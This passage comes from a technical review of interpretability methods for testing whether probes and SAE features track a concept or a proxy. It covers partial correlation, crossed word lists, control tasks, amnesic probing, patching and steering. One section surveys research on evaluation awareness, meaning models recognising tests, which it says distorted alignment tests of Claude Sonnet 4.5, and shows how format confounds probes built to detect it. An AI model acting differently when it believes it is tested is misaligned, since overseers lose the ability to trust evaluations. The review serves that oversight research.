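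Klein's numbers are approximate because the edits were imperfect. Agreement between the two judges was poor to moderate. The restaurant reviews had human labels, and by those labels 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, but the judges had also rejected half of the correct pairs. Two other language models judged that 12–22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or were broken text. Using all the edits instead of only the accepted ones made the service figures larger but left the ranking of the probes much the same.

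Klein tested only linear probes, not SAE features, on two models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results also show what a probe's score responds to in the text, not how the model uses that information.

### When tests look like tests

Klein created the strongest correlations by choosing which texts to train on, but for some concepts the usual data already contain such correlations. One such concept is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which had distorted Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate real evaluation prompts from real deployment prompts, which come from ordinary use. But evaluation prompts are often multiple-choice questions, while users write more freely, so a probe could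 succeed by recognising the layout.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from format with a 2×2 design that paired each context (evaluation or deployment) with each format (benchmark or free-form). The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The user prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model turn user prompts into benchmark-style questions. For free-form evaluation prompts, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

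Length was an obvious shortcut because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user prompts a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and drew the same number of user prompts for each group. This produced two sets of 1,076 prompts with similar lengths.

The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, as in earlier work. Devbunova trained the paired probe on all four cells so that format no longer indicated the context. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation from its layer 24 activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

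| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications depended almost entirely on format and hardly at all on context. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout left nearly all of them classified as deployment, so the probe was not responding to formal language in general. A probe can thus depend on a surface property other than word length or register.

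The language model that turned user prompts into benchmark questions sometimes filled in an answer, which initially hid part of the effect. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the reformatted prompts as evaluation with those answers present, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

### Did paired training find the concept?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but a probe could reach the same scores by learning to recognise ShareGPT requests, exam questions and MuTual dialogues, without representing evaluation. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, in its original form or rewritten, and no evaluation prompt did. All four cells were in the probe's training data, and the test set was a random 20% of the same pool.

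The MuTual result makes this explanation more plausible. MuTual's dialogues come from English listening exams for Chinese students, but Devbunova used only their opening lines. A line in which a man tells a colleague that she looks busy contains no question or sign of a test, and counts as evaluation only because of the dataset it comes from. The public version of MuTual is also all in lower case, with spaces before punctuation and "m :" or "f :" before each speaker's words. If the opening lines kept this unusual formatting, they would be easy to recognise. They were also shorter than the other prompts, because only benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts were matched for length.

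Devbunova also ran the paired probe on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and it classified none of them as evaluation. Yet it classified all of MuTual's opening lines as evaluation, even though they, like harmful requests in plain language, may not look like a test. The main difference is that MuTual was in the probe's training data. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues had reported that their own probes correctly classified current safety evaluations.

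A fairer test would use probes trained on other data. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues came close to this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), where they trained probes on separate contrasting prompts and applied them to Devbunova's dataset. Across ten Gemma models, the AUC was 0.63–0.75 at the best layer and 0.46–0.60 averaged over all layers. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results inflates the best-layer figures. Some information about context may therefore carry over, but far less than the paired probe's near-perfect scores suggest. Devbunova used a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

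Nayan and colleagues also looked at SAE features, which Klein had left out. Feature 547 in Gemma-3-1B depends on format and style. It looked like an evaluation feature, with an average activation of 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts, only because of the mix of prompts in each group. On prompts in benchmark format, its average was between 1.0 and 2.7 in both contexts. On free-form prompts, it was 44.6 for MuTual lines, 13.8 for ordinary user prompts and 46.6 for the same kind of user prompt in formal language.

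Feature 15800's activation averaged 12.3 on the original benchmark questions and at most 1.7 everywhere else, including on user prompts in benchmark format, so it doesn't simply detect the format. It was also almost inactive on MuTual lines (0.04), so it may respond to something specific to the original benchmarks. Nayan and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

### Matched pairs of prompts

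Another approach builds the probe without comparing datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. For example, one prompt contains "You are talking to a real user:" and its partner "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each layer, they subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on the other and averaged the 16 differences. The resulting direction is therefore unaffected by differences in topic or layout between benchmarks and chats.

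Heidari and colleagues tested the directions on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Every model had at least one layer where the AUC exceeded 0.7, while random directions averaged about 0.5. They argue that the directions are unlikely to reflect surface properties because the pairs were matched, but they acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length.

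Matching the pairs controls for confounds when the direction is built, but not when it is tested. If the direction for "AI evaluator" overlaps with one for, say, role-play instructions, and MASK contains more of those, the probe will separate the datasets without detecting evaluation in either. Such overlap can survive balanced training, as it did in Klein's service probes, which stayed somewhat sensitive to food. A result from one model in the study is a specific reason for caution. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens in Nemotron-49B, the middle layers still separated the two datasets, but in reverse, with an AUC of about 0.3.

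The random directions are also a weaker control than they seem. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, and their AUCs add up to 1, so the average AUC is 0.5 even when the two datasets are easy to separate. The spread of individual AUCs around 0.5 is more informative. Heidari and colleagues report little spread, but a random direction also differs from one built from real prompts.

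They then compared the probe's score on each MASK prompt with what the model wrote. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The correlation between its ratings and the probe's scores was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the average rating rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 3. But a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might make a model mention evaluators without encoding any recognition of being tested.

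The judge's ratings also depended on its instructions. With a looser prompt and a scale from 0 to 100, it gave scores above zero to 57–67% of responses from the Olmo models after their later training, compared with 3–6% under the original instructions. Most of the additional cases the researchers read were about the role the model had to play and did not mention a test.

### A different prompt gives a different direction

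Heidari and colleagues used one set of pairs, so their study does not show how much the results depend on the wording. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, followed each with the same tasks, and combined the introductions into 36 contrasts. Each contrast gave one direction per model.

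Directions built from the same contrast but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but those built from different contrasts had an average similarity of only 0.37. If all 36 contrasts had isolated the same concept, their directions should have been much closer. They do share something, since unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

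Noël scored the directions on 400 prompts from an existing dataset. The evaluation examples in it are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier given only the words that occurred in each prompt separated the two with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" predicted evaluation, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.595. A direction that responds to multiple-choice wording would therefore score very well on these prompts.

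This affects another result from Nayan and colleagues, who used the same dataset. They report that a probe on Gemma-2-9B kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, while the model's own ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, and they conclude that the model's representation of evaluation does not depend on format. But the rewrites only added fixed text before or after each prompt. The original wording, which lets a word-based classifier reach 0.993, was still there, so the probe's 0.98 does not show that it detected anything beyond that wording.

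Noël also built directions that could contain no consistent information about evaluation. The published construction averages the differences between 204 pairs of prompts, and Noël reversed a random selection of those differences before averaging. A direction's score was the largest distance of its AUC from 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

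### Does awareness grow with model size?

The choice of prompt matters most when researchers use a probe to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that probe scores rose with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models and found that the relationship within a model family was irregular or negative.

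Noël reproduced both patterns by changing only the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a direction's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 and was positive for 21 of the 36 contrasts. One introduction described human supervisors monitoring the model's session. It gave a correlation of 0.94 when contrasted with a description of an agent halfway through a job, but −0.82 when contrasted with a description of a private everyday chat.

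Correlations across four models can vary widely by chance, so Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, which shows that they depend on the contrast and not just on which prompts were tested. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although positive ones were more common in each family.

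In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed from one contrast to another, which adding test prompts cannot correct. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine contrasts, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores imply. The exact figures come from four models and did not hold for the other families.

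This doesn't show that models fail to represent evaluation, and Noël doesn't claim it does. Chaudhary and colleagues' finding also survived the one correction Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers raises every score somewhat, and correcting for this lowered the correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Testing meaningless directions on the same models would be a stronger check, but it would require the original prompts and new runs of all 15 models.

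## How can one test whether a proxy captures a feature or only correlates with it?

A proxy and its rival explanations make the same predictions about most ordinary text, so collecting more of it rarely helps distinguish them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, to tell whether a feature tracks long words or technical vocabulary, a researcher needs texts in which one varies and the other does not.

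### Rival explanations and where they disagree

Suppose an SAE feature has a correlation of 0.49 with average word length, and the passages that activate it most contain words such as "electrolytes" and "photosynthesis". The feature might respond to long words, technical vocabulary, words of Greek or Latin origin, or any word in a scientific passage. The first step is to write down what each explanation predicts in cases where their predictions differ.

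| Text | Long words | Technical vocabulary | Greek or Latin origin | Scientific passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ion" in a chemistry textbook | inactive | active | active | active |
| "ion" in a list of unrelated words | inactive | active | active | inactive |
| "strawberries" in a chemistry textbook | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| "pen" in a shopping list | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |

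Writing this table before measuring anything makes it harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results. Word frequency and the number of tokens in a word are also rival explanations for almost any list of long words, and the researcher can control for them by matching words on both.

### Fresh text, at every level of activation

The second step is to measure specificity and sensitivity on text that played no part in finding or labelling the feature. Suppose readers who can't see the feature's activity label 100,000 words of new text as technical or plain, with these results:

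| Kind of word | Words | Words that activate the feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long technical | 3,600 | 1,800 | 50% |
| Short technical | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| Long plain | 14,400 | 360 | 2.5% |
| Short plain | 80,800 | 240 | 0.3% |

Of the 3,000 words that activate the feature, 72% are long and 80% are technical, so word length, the wrong explanation, scores almost as well on specificity as technical vocabulary. Sensitivity separates the two, because the feature is active on only 12% of long words but 50% of technical ones.

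Specificity may be much lower for weak activations, as it was for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. For example, technical words might make up 98% of the strongest third of a feature's activations, 87% of the middle third and only 55% of the weakest third.

### Partial correlation and its trap

Researchers often try to separate correlated explanations by calculation instead of looking for unusual cases. Suppose the feature depends only on register (how technical a text is), and that the feature and length each correlate with register at 0.7. If nothing else links length to the feature, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, as in the example.

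The partial correlation between feature F and length L, controlling for register R, is the correlation that remains after subtracting what a linear regression on R predicts for each:

r(F, L given R) = (r_FL − r_FR r_LR) / √((1 − r_FR²)(1 − r_LR²))

If the researcher measures register exactly, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. Length then adds nothing, which is correct.

But nobody can measure register exactly. Readers' ratings contain errors, and the reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from register itself. With a reliability of 0.6, every correlation with register shrinks by a factor of √0.6, so 0.7 becomes 0.54. The partial correlation is now

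(0.49 − 0.294) / (1 − 0.294) ≈ 0.28

where 0.294 is the square of the unrounded 0.54. With 200 texts, this false result would be about four standard errors from zero.

| Reliability of the register ratings | Length and feature, controlling for register | Register and feature, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

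When the reliability of the register ratings is below 0.49, word length looks like the better explanation even though the feature doesn't respond to length. A program counts letters without error, so length picks up the part of register that the ratings miss. Partial correlation therefore favours proxies that can be measured exactly over concepts that are hard to measure, such as formality.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33.

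More data makes this problem worse. When Westfall and Yarkoni set all the relevant correlations to 0.2 and reliability to 0.4, a sample of 30,000 produced a false positive 76% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Interpretability researchers can easily measure a feature on millions of tokens, so even a very small p-value does little to rule out a false positive.

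More reliable ratings reduce the false partial correlation. If five readers make independent errors and each has a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.88, and the false partial correlation drops to 0.10. Averaging five runs of the same language model would help less, because the runs would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

### Several measures of one concept

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities that no single observation defines, such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a quality a construct and argued that researchers should validate a test of it by checking a network of predictions about the construct. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two kinds of evidence that such a test needs. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same quality agree, and discriminant validity means that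 measures of different qualities agree less, even when they use the same method.

A feature for technical register should therefore correlate more strongly with several measures of register than with measures of length. Suppose the researcher adds a second measure of register, the share of words that appear in specialist glossaries, and its reliability is 0.5. The feature correlates at 0.54 with the readers' ratings, 0.49 with the glossary measure and 0.49 with length. The raw correlations for length and the glossary measure are equal because measurement error hides the difference.

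The second measure makes it possible to correct for the error. If the two measures of register make independent errors, their correlation with each other is 0.548, and the squared correlation between the feature and register itself is

0.542 × 0.495 / 0.548 ≈ 0.49

which gives the true correlation of 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 for length and register, and the partial correlation between length and the feature returns to zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which apply this idea more generally.

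The correction assumes that the errors are independent. A glossary that omits short terms such as "ion" produces errors that correlate with word length. Two measures can also share a method without the researcher noticing. If one language model both writes the feature's explanation and rates the texts, the explanation and ratings may agree because of that model's biases.

### Crossing length with technical vocabulary

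The third step breaks the correlation by choosing words instead of correcting for it afterwards. The researcher collects equal numbers of short and long words, both technical and plain, and puts each into the same neutral sentence. Invented words add a further check, because they have a length and a spelling but no established meaning. Suppose each group contains 100 words:

| Group | Examples | Words that activate the feature |
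|---|---|---|
| Short technical | ion, axon, flux | 52 |
| Long technical | electrolyte, chromosome | 55 |
| Short plain | soup, lamp | 2 |
| Long plain | grandmother, strawberries | 4 |
| Long invented, plain ending | flomberdasket | 3 |
| Long invented, scientific ending | trovelinase | 31 |

Among the real words, length raises the share that activate the feature by 3 percentage points for technical vocabulary and by 2 for plain vocabulary. The average effect of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 4. Technical vocabulary raises the share by 50 or 51 points, depending on length. A scientific ending is often enough for an invented word to activate the feature, but "ion", "axon" and "flux" activate it without one, so endings can't be the whole explanation.

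The groups of words being compared need a similar mix of common and rare words, and a similar number of tokens per word in the model's vocabulary. "Axon", for example, is much rarer than "grandmother". Token counts matter because if the researcher records the highest activation on any token of a word, words with more tokens have more chances to score highly. Invented words don't occur in ordinary text and usually take several tokens, so it is only fair to compare them with other invented words.

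Words that are hard to classify can reintroduce the confound. Long words are more often technical, so a long word that readers label plain is more likely to be mislabeled than a short word with the same label. The researcher should therefore use only words whose labels all the readers agree on.

Words with two senses allow an even closer match. "Cell" has the same letters, tokens and frequency in a passage about viruses as in one about prisons. A feature that is active only in the virus passage is responding to something other than the word's form, which could be either its biological sense or the topic of the passage.

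### Edits and placebos

Isolated words in a neutral sentence are unusual text, so the fourth step is to edit natural passages. The researcher changes one property at a time and compares the feature's activity before and after. Suppose many edits of three kinds produce these average changes:

| Example of an edit | What it changes | Average change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| "a chapter about strawberries" → "a chapter about electrolytes" | technical vocabulary (both words have 12 letters) | +3.6 |
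| "a chapter about ions" → "a chapter about electrolytes" | length (both words are technical) | +0.2 |
| "a chapter about ions" → "a section about ions" | neither | +0.1 |

Length edits have little more effect than the placebo edits in the last row, so these results count against length. Increases and decreases can cancel in an average, as they did for Klein's service probes, so the researcher should also report the typical size of the changes, ignoring sign.

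Few edits change only one property. Replacing "strawberries" with "electrolytes" also changes the subject from food to chemistry, so the first row can't distinguish a feature for technical vocabulary from one for chemistry. Edits that introduce legal terms such as "tort" and "lien" would help tell the two apart. Inserting technical words into unrelated text, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning cues, would show only that the words are enough to activate the feature.

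### Reading the disagreements

In the fifth step, the researcher reads a sample of the words in the fresh text on which the feature and the label disagree. The label "technical vocabulary" fails on 600 plain words that activate the feature and 2,400 technical words that don't. Suppose half of those 600 plain words are official terms such as "remuneration" and "notwithstanding". Calling the feature "specialist vocabulary" would then raise its specificity from 80% to 90%. But its sensitivity might fall, because the new label also covers official terms that don't activate the feature.

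If the technical words on which the feature is inactive are mostly everyday words with a technical sense, such as "force" and "field", the feature may follow word forms more than meanings. If another feature is active on them, as the feature for "short" was in Gemma-2-2B, the SAE has divided the concept between features. Readers may also have mislabelled some of the words.

These disagreements can't also serve as evidence for the revised explanation, so the researcher needs to state a new prediction, such as that the feature will be active on about half of all legal terms, and test it on new text.

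### What control tasks rule out

Before testing how a model uses technical vocabulary, a researcher can use a probe to check whether the activations contain that information, but a flexible probe might memorise which words are technical. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured such memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

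| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. The first gave slightly higher accuracy, but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0 for linear probes).

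A probe can have high selectivity without measuring the intended property if that property has a close correlate. Suppose a probe for technical vocabulary actually relies on word length. It will do fairly well on the real labels and badly on random ones, because length predicts only the real labels, so its selectivity will be high. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far, for properties with close correlates, in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

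Researchers can detect this mistake with a different control, in which they shuffle the real labels only among words of the same length. If 20% of eleven-letter words are labeled technical, 20% still are after the shuffle, so a probe that relies only on length will do equally well on both sets of labels. Any advantage on the real labels must come from something other than length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position when testing its probes. The probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with activations from early in the chain. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUC difference of 0.28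 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detected more than position.

Random labels also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the paper, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. A control task does not completely isolate the probe's contribution, because how easily a probe can recognise individual words also depends on the activations.

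### Removing a property from the activations

Even if a probe finds exactly the right property, the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the property and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property and subtracted the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w:

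h_new = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. For properties with more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they encode, so the study also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT when its input included the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

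| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT clearly depended on part of speech for this task but not on where phrases start, although a probe could detect both. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing each property. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, even though it looks the most dramatic, because the procedure removed 738 directions and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

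A second control tests whether removing a property also removes information correlated with it. After removing a property, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label for it as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of that one property could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information too. These figures slightly overstate how much accuracy was recovered by restoring the lost property, because adding a label and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

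A probe trained on ordinary text to detect word length will also learn directions for technical vocabulary, so removing the directions it learns will remove both. Training the probe on the crossed word lists would reduce this confound. If the removal does not impair the model, the result is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

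### Intervening on the feature

The sixth step is to change the feature and observe the model's output. The earlier steps showed what the feature responds to, but the model may use it for something else or not at all. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

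Ablating the feature can also help distinguish the two explanations. If the model uses the feature to represent technical vocabulary, ablation should make technical words less likely as the next token, whether they are short like "ion" or long like "electrolyte". If the model uses it to represent length, ablation should affect something that depends on length, such as where lines break in fixed-width text. If ablation makes both short and long technical words less likely but doesn't change line breaks, that would be good evidence against length, provided that ablating other features with similar activity doesn't have the same effect.

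Ablation, patching and steering support different conclusions:

- Ablation shows whether the output on the tested texts depends on the feature. If nothing changes, another component may have compensated.
- Patching replaces the feature's value with its value on a different text. If the output changes to match that text, the replacement was enough to cause the change, but the model may not normally work this way.
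- Steering, which often pushes the feature beyond its usual range, shows that someone can control the output with the feature, not that the feature represents the concept.

A small effect is hard to interpret without a benchmark, because the feature might be the wrong one or the model might make little use of the concept. The researcher can build a benchmark direction from labelled texts by subtracting the average activations on all words from the average on technical words. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for names in a sentence-completion task. Using some SAEs trained on that task, they could change which name the model had encoded about as well as they could with the benchmark directions. If the benchmark has a large effect and the feature has almost none, the feature is probably not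 the one the model relies on.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A successful patch can be misleading evidence about a proxy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output. The network has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit correlates perfectly with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

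Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works even though the network never uses this direction to copy the number. The direction passes this causal test because it combines the first unit, which only correlates with the input, with the second, which affects the output.

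Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. An optimiser searched one of the model's feed-forward blocks for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, yet patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions at that point have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

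Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these are ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the check can reject a correct direction. When they remove the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output in the tiny network, patching along the rest has only 20% of the original effect.

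That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, the patch has its full effect. But the misleading direction leaves the same remainder, so both directions pass the rescaled check in this network. The tiny network shows how a patch can mislead, but it is a poor test of the proposed check.

The evidence from GPT-2 is more informative, though Wu and colleagues dispute it too. The misleading patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so patching one matters if it removes nearly half of a preference, even if it rarely changes the answer. Both arguments have merit, but patching the whole block gives an independent reason for doubt. If a block contributes nothing to the correct answer,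 a successful patch along one direction inside it needs further support.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can change other concepts along with the intended one. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features correlated with only one of the four concepts, although a concept was typically spread over about ten features.

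They then steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. A feature's steering selectivity was the change in its own concept divided by the total change in all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE design and how strongly the concepts correlated in the training data. Because the denominator is a total, the score can be below 1 even when the intended concept changed more than any other. Still, the features were much less specific in what they changed than in what they responded to.

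Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features did not cause the side effects. In the main test, the researchers set each feature to five times its highest normal value, so smaller changes might have fewer side effects. For the feature in the example, a researcher should measure word length, formality and subject as well as technical vocabulary after steering. If all four change, the output alone can't show which of them the feature represents.

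Reports of such experiments often suggest more than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. For example, a paper might say that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that patching the component changes the output. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs like "encodes". The study attributes the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

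The table applies each test to word length as a proxy for the feature.

| Test | What it can establish | Result that would count against word length | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity and sensitivity on fresh text | How closely long words match the feature's activity | The feature is inactive on most long words | Why the two match |
| Partial correlation | Whether length predicts activity beyond a measured rival | The correlation vanishes after controlling for register | That a remaining correlation is real, if the ratings of register contain errors |
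| Several measures of each concept | Whether activity follows register or length across methods | After correction for errors, register explains the link with length | Anything reliable, if the measures share errors |
| Crossed word lists | Whether length matters when technical vocabulary stays the same | "Ion" activates the feature and "strawberries" does not | How the feature behaves in ordinary passages |
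| Edits with placebos | Whether changing length changes activity | Length edits do no more than placebos | Which property matters, if an edit changes several |
| Reading disagreements | What the proxy misses or wrongly includes | The mismatches follow another property | That a revised explanation is right, without new text |
| Control task with random labels | How much a probe could gain by memorising words | A length probe does nearly as well on random labels | Whether the probe uses length or a correlate |
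| Amnesic probing | Whether predictions depend on removable information about length | Removing length does no more damage than removing random directions | That the model never uses length |
| Ablation | Whether the output depends on the feature | Technical words become less likely, but line breaks stay the same | That an unchanged output means the feature has no use |
| Patching | Whether the feature's value is enough to change the output | Values from texts with longer words do not affect length-dependent output | That the model normally uses this route |
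| Steering | Whether the feature can control the output | Vocabulary becomes more technical at the same word length | What the feature represents |
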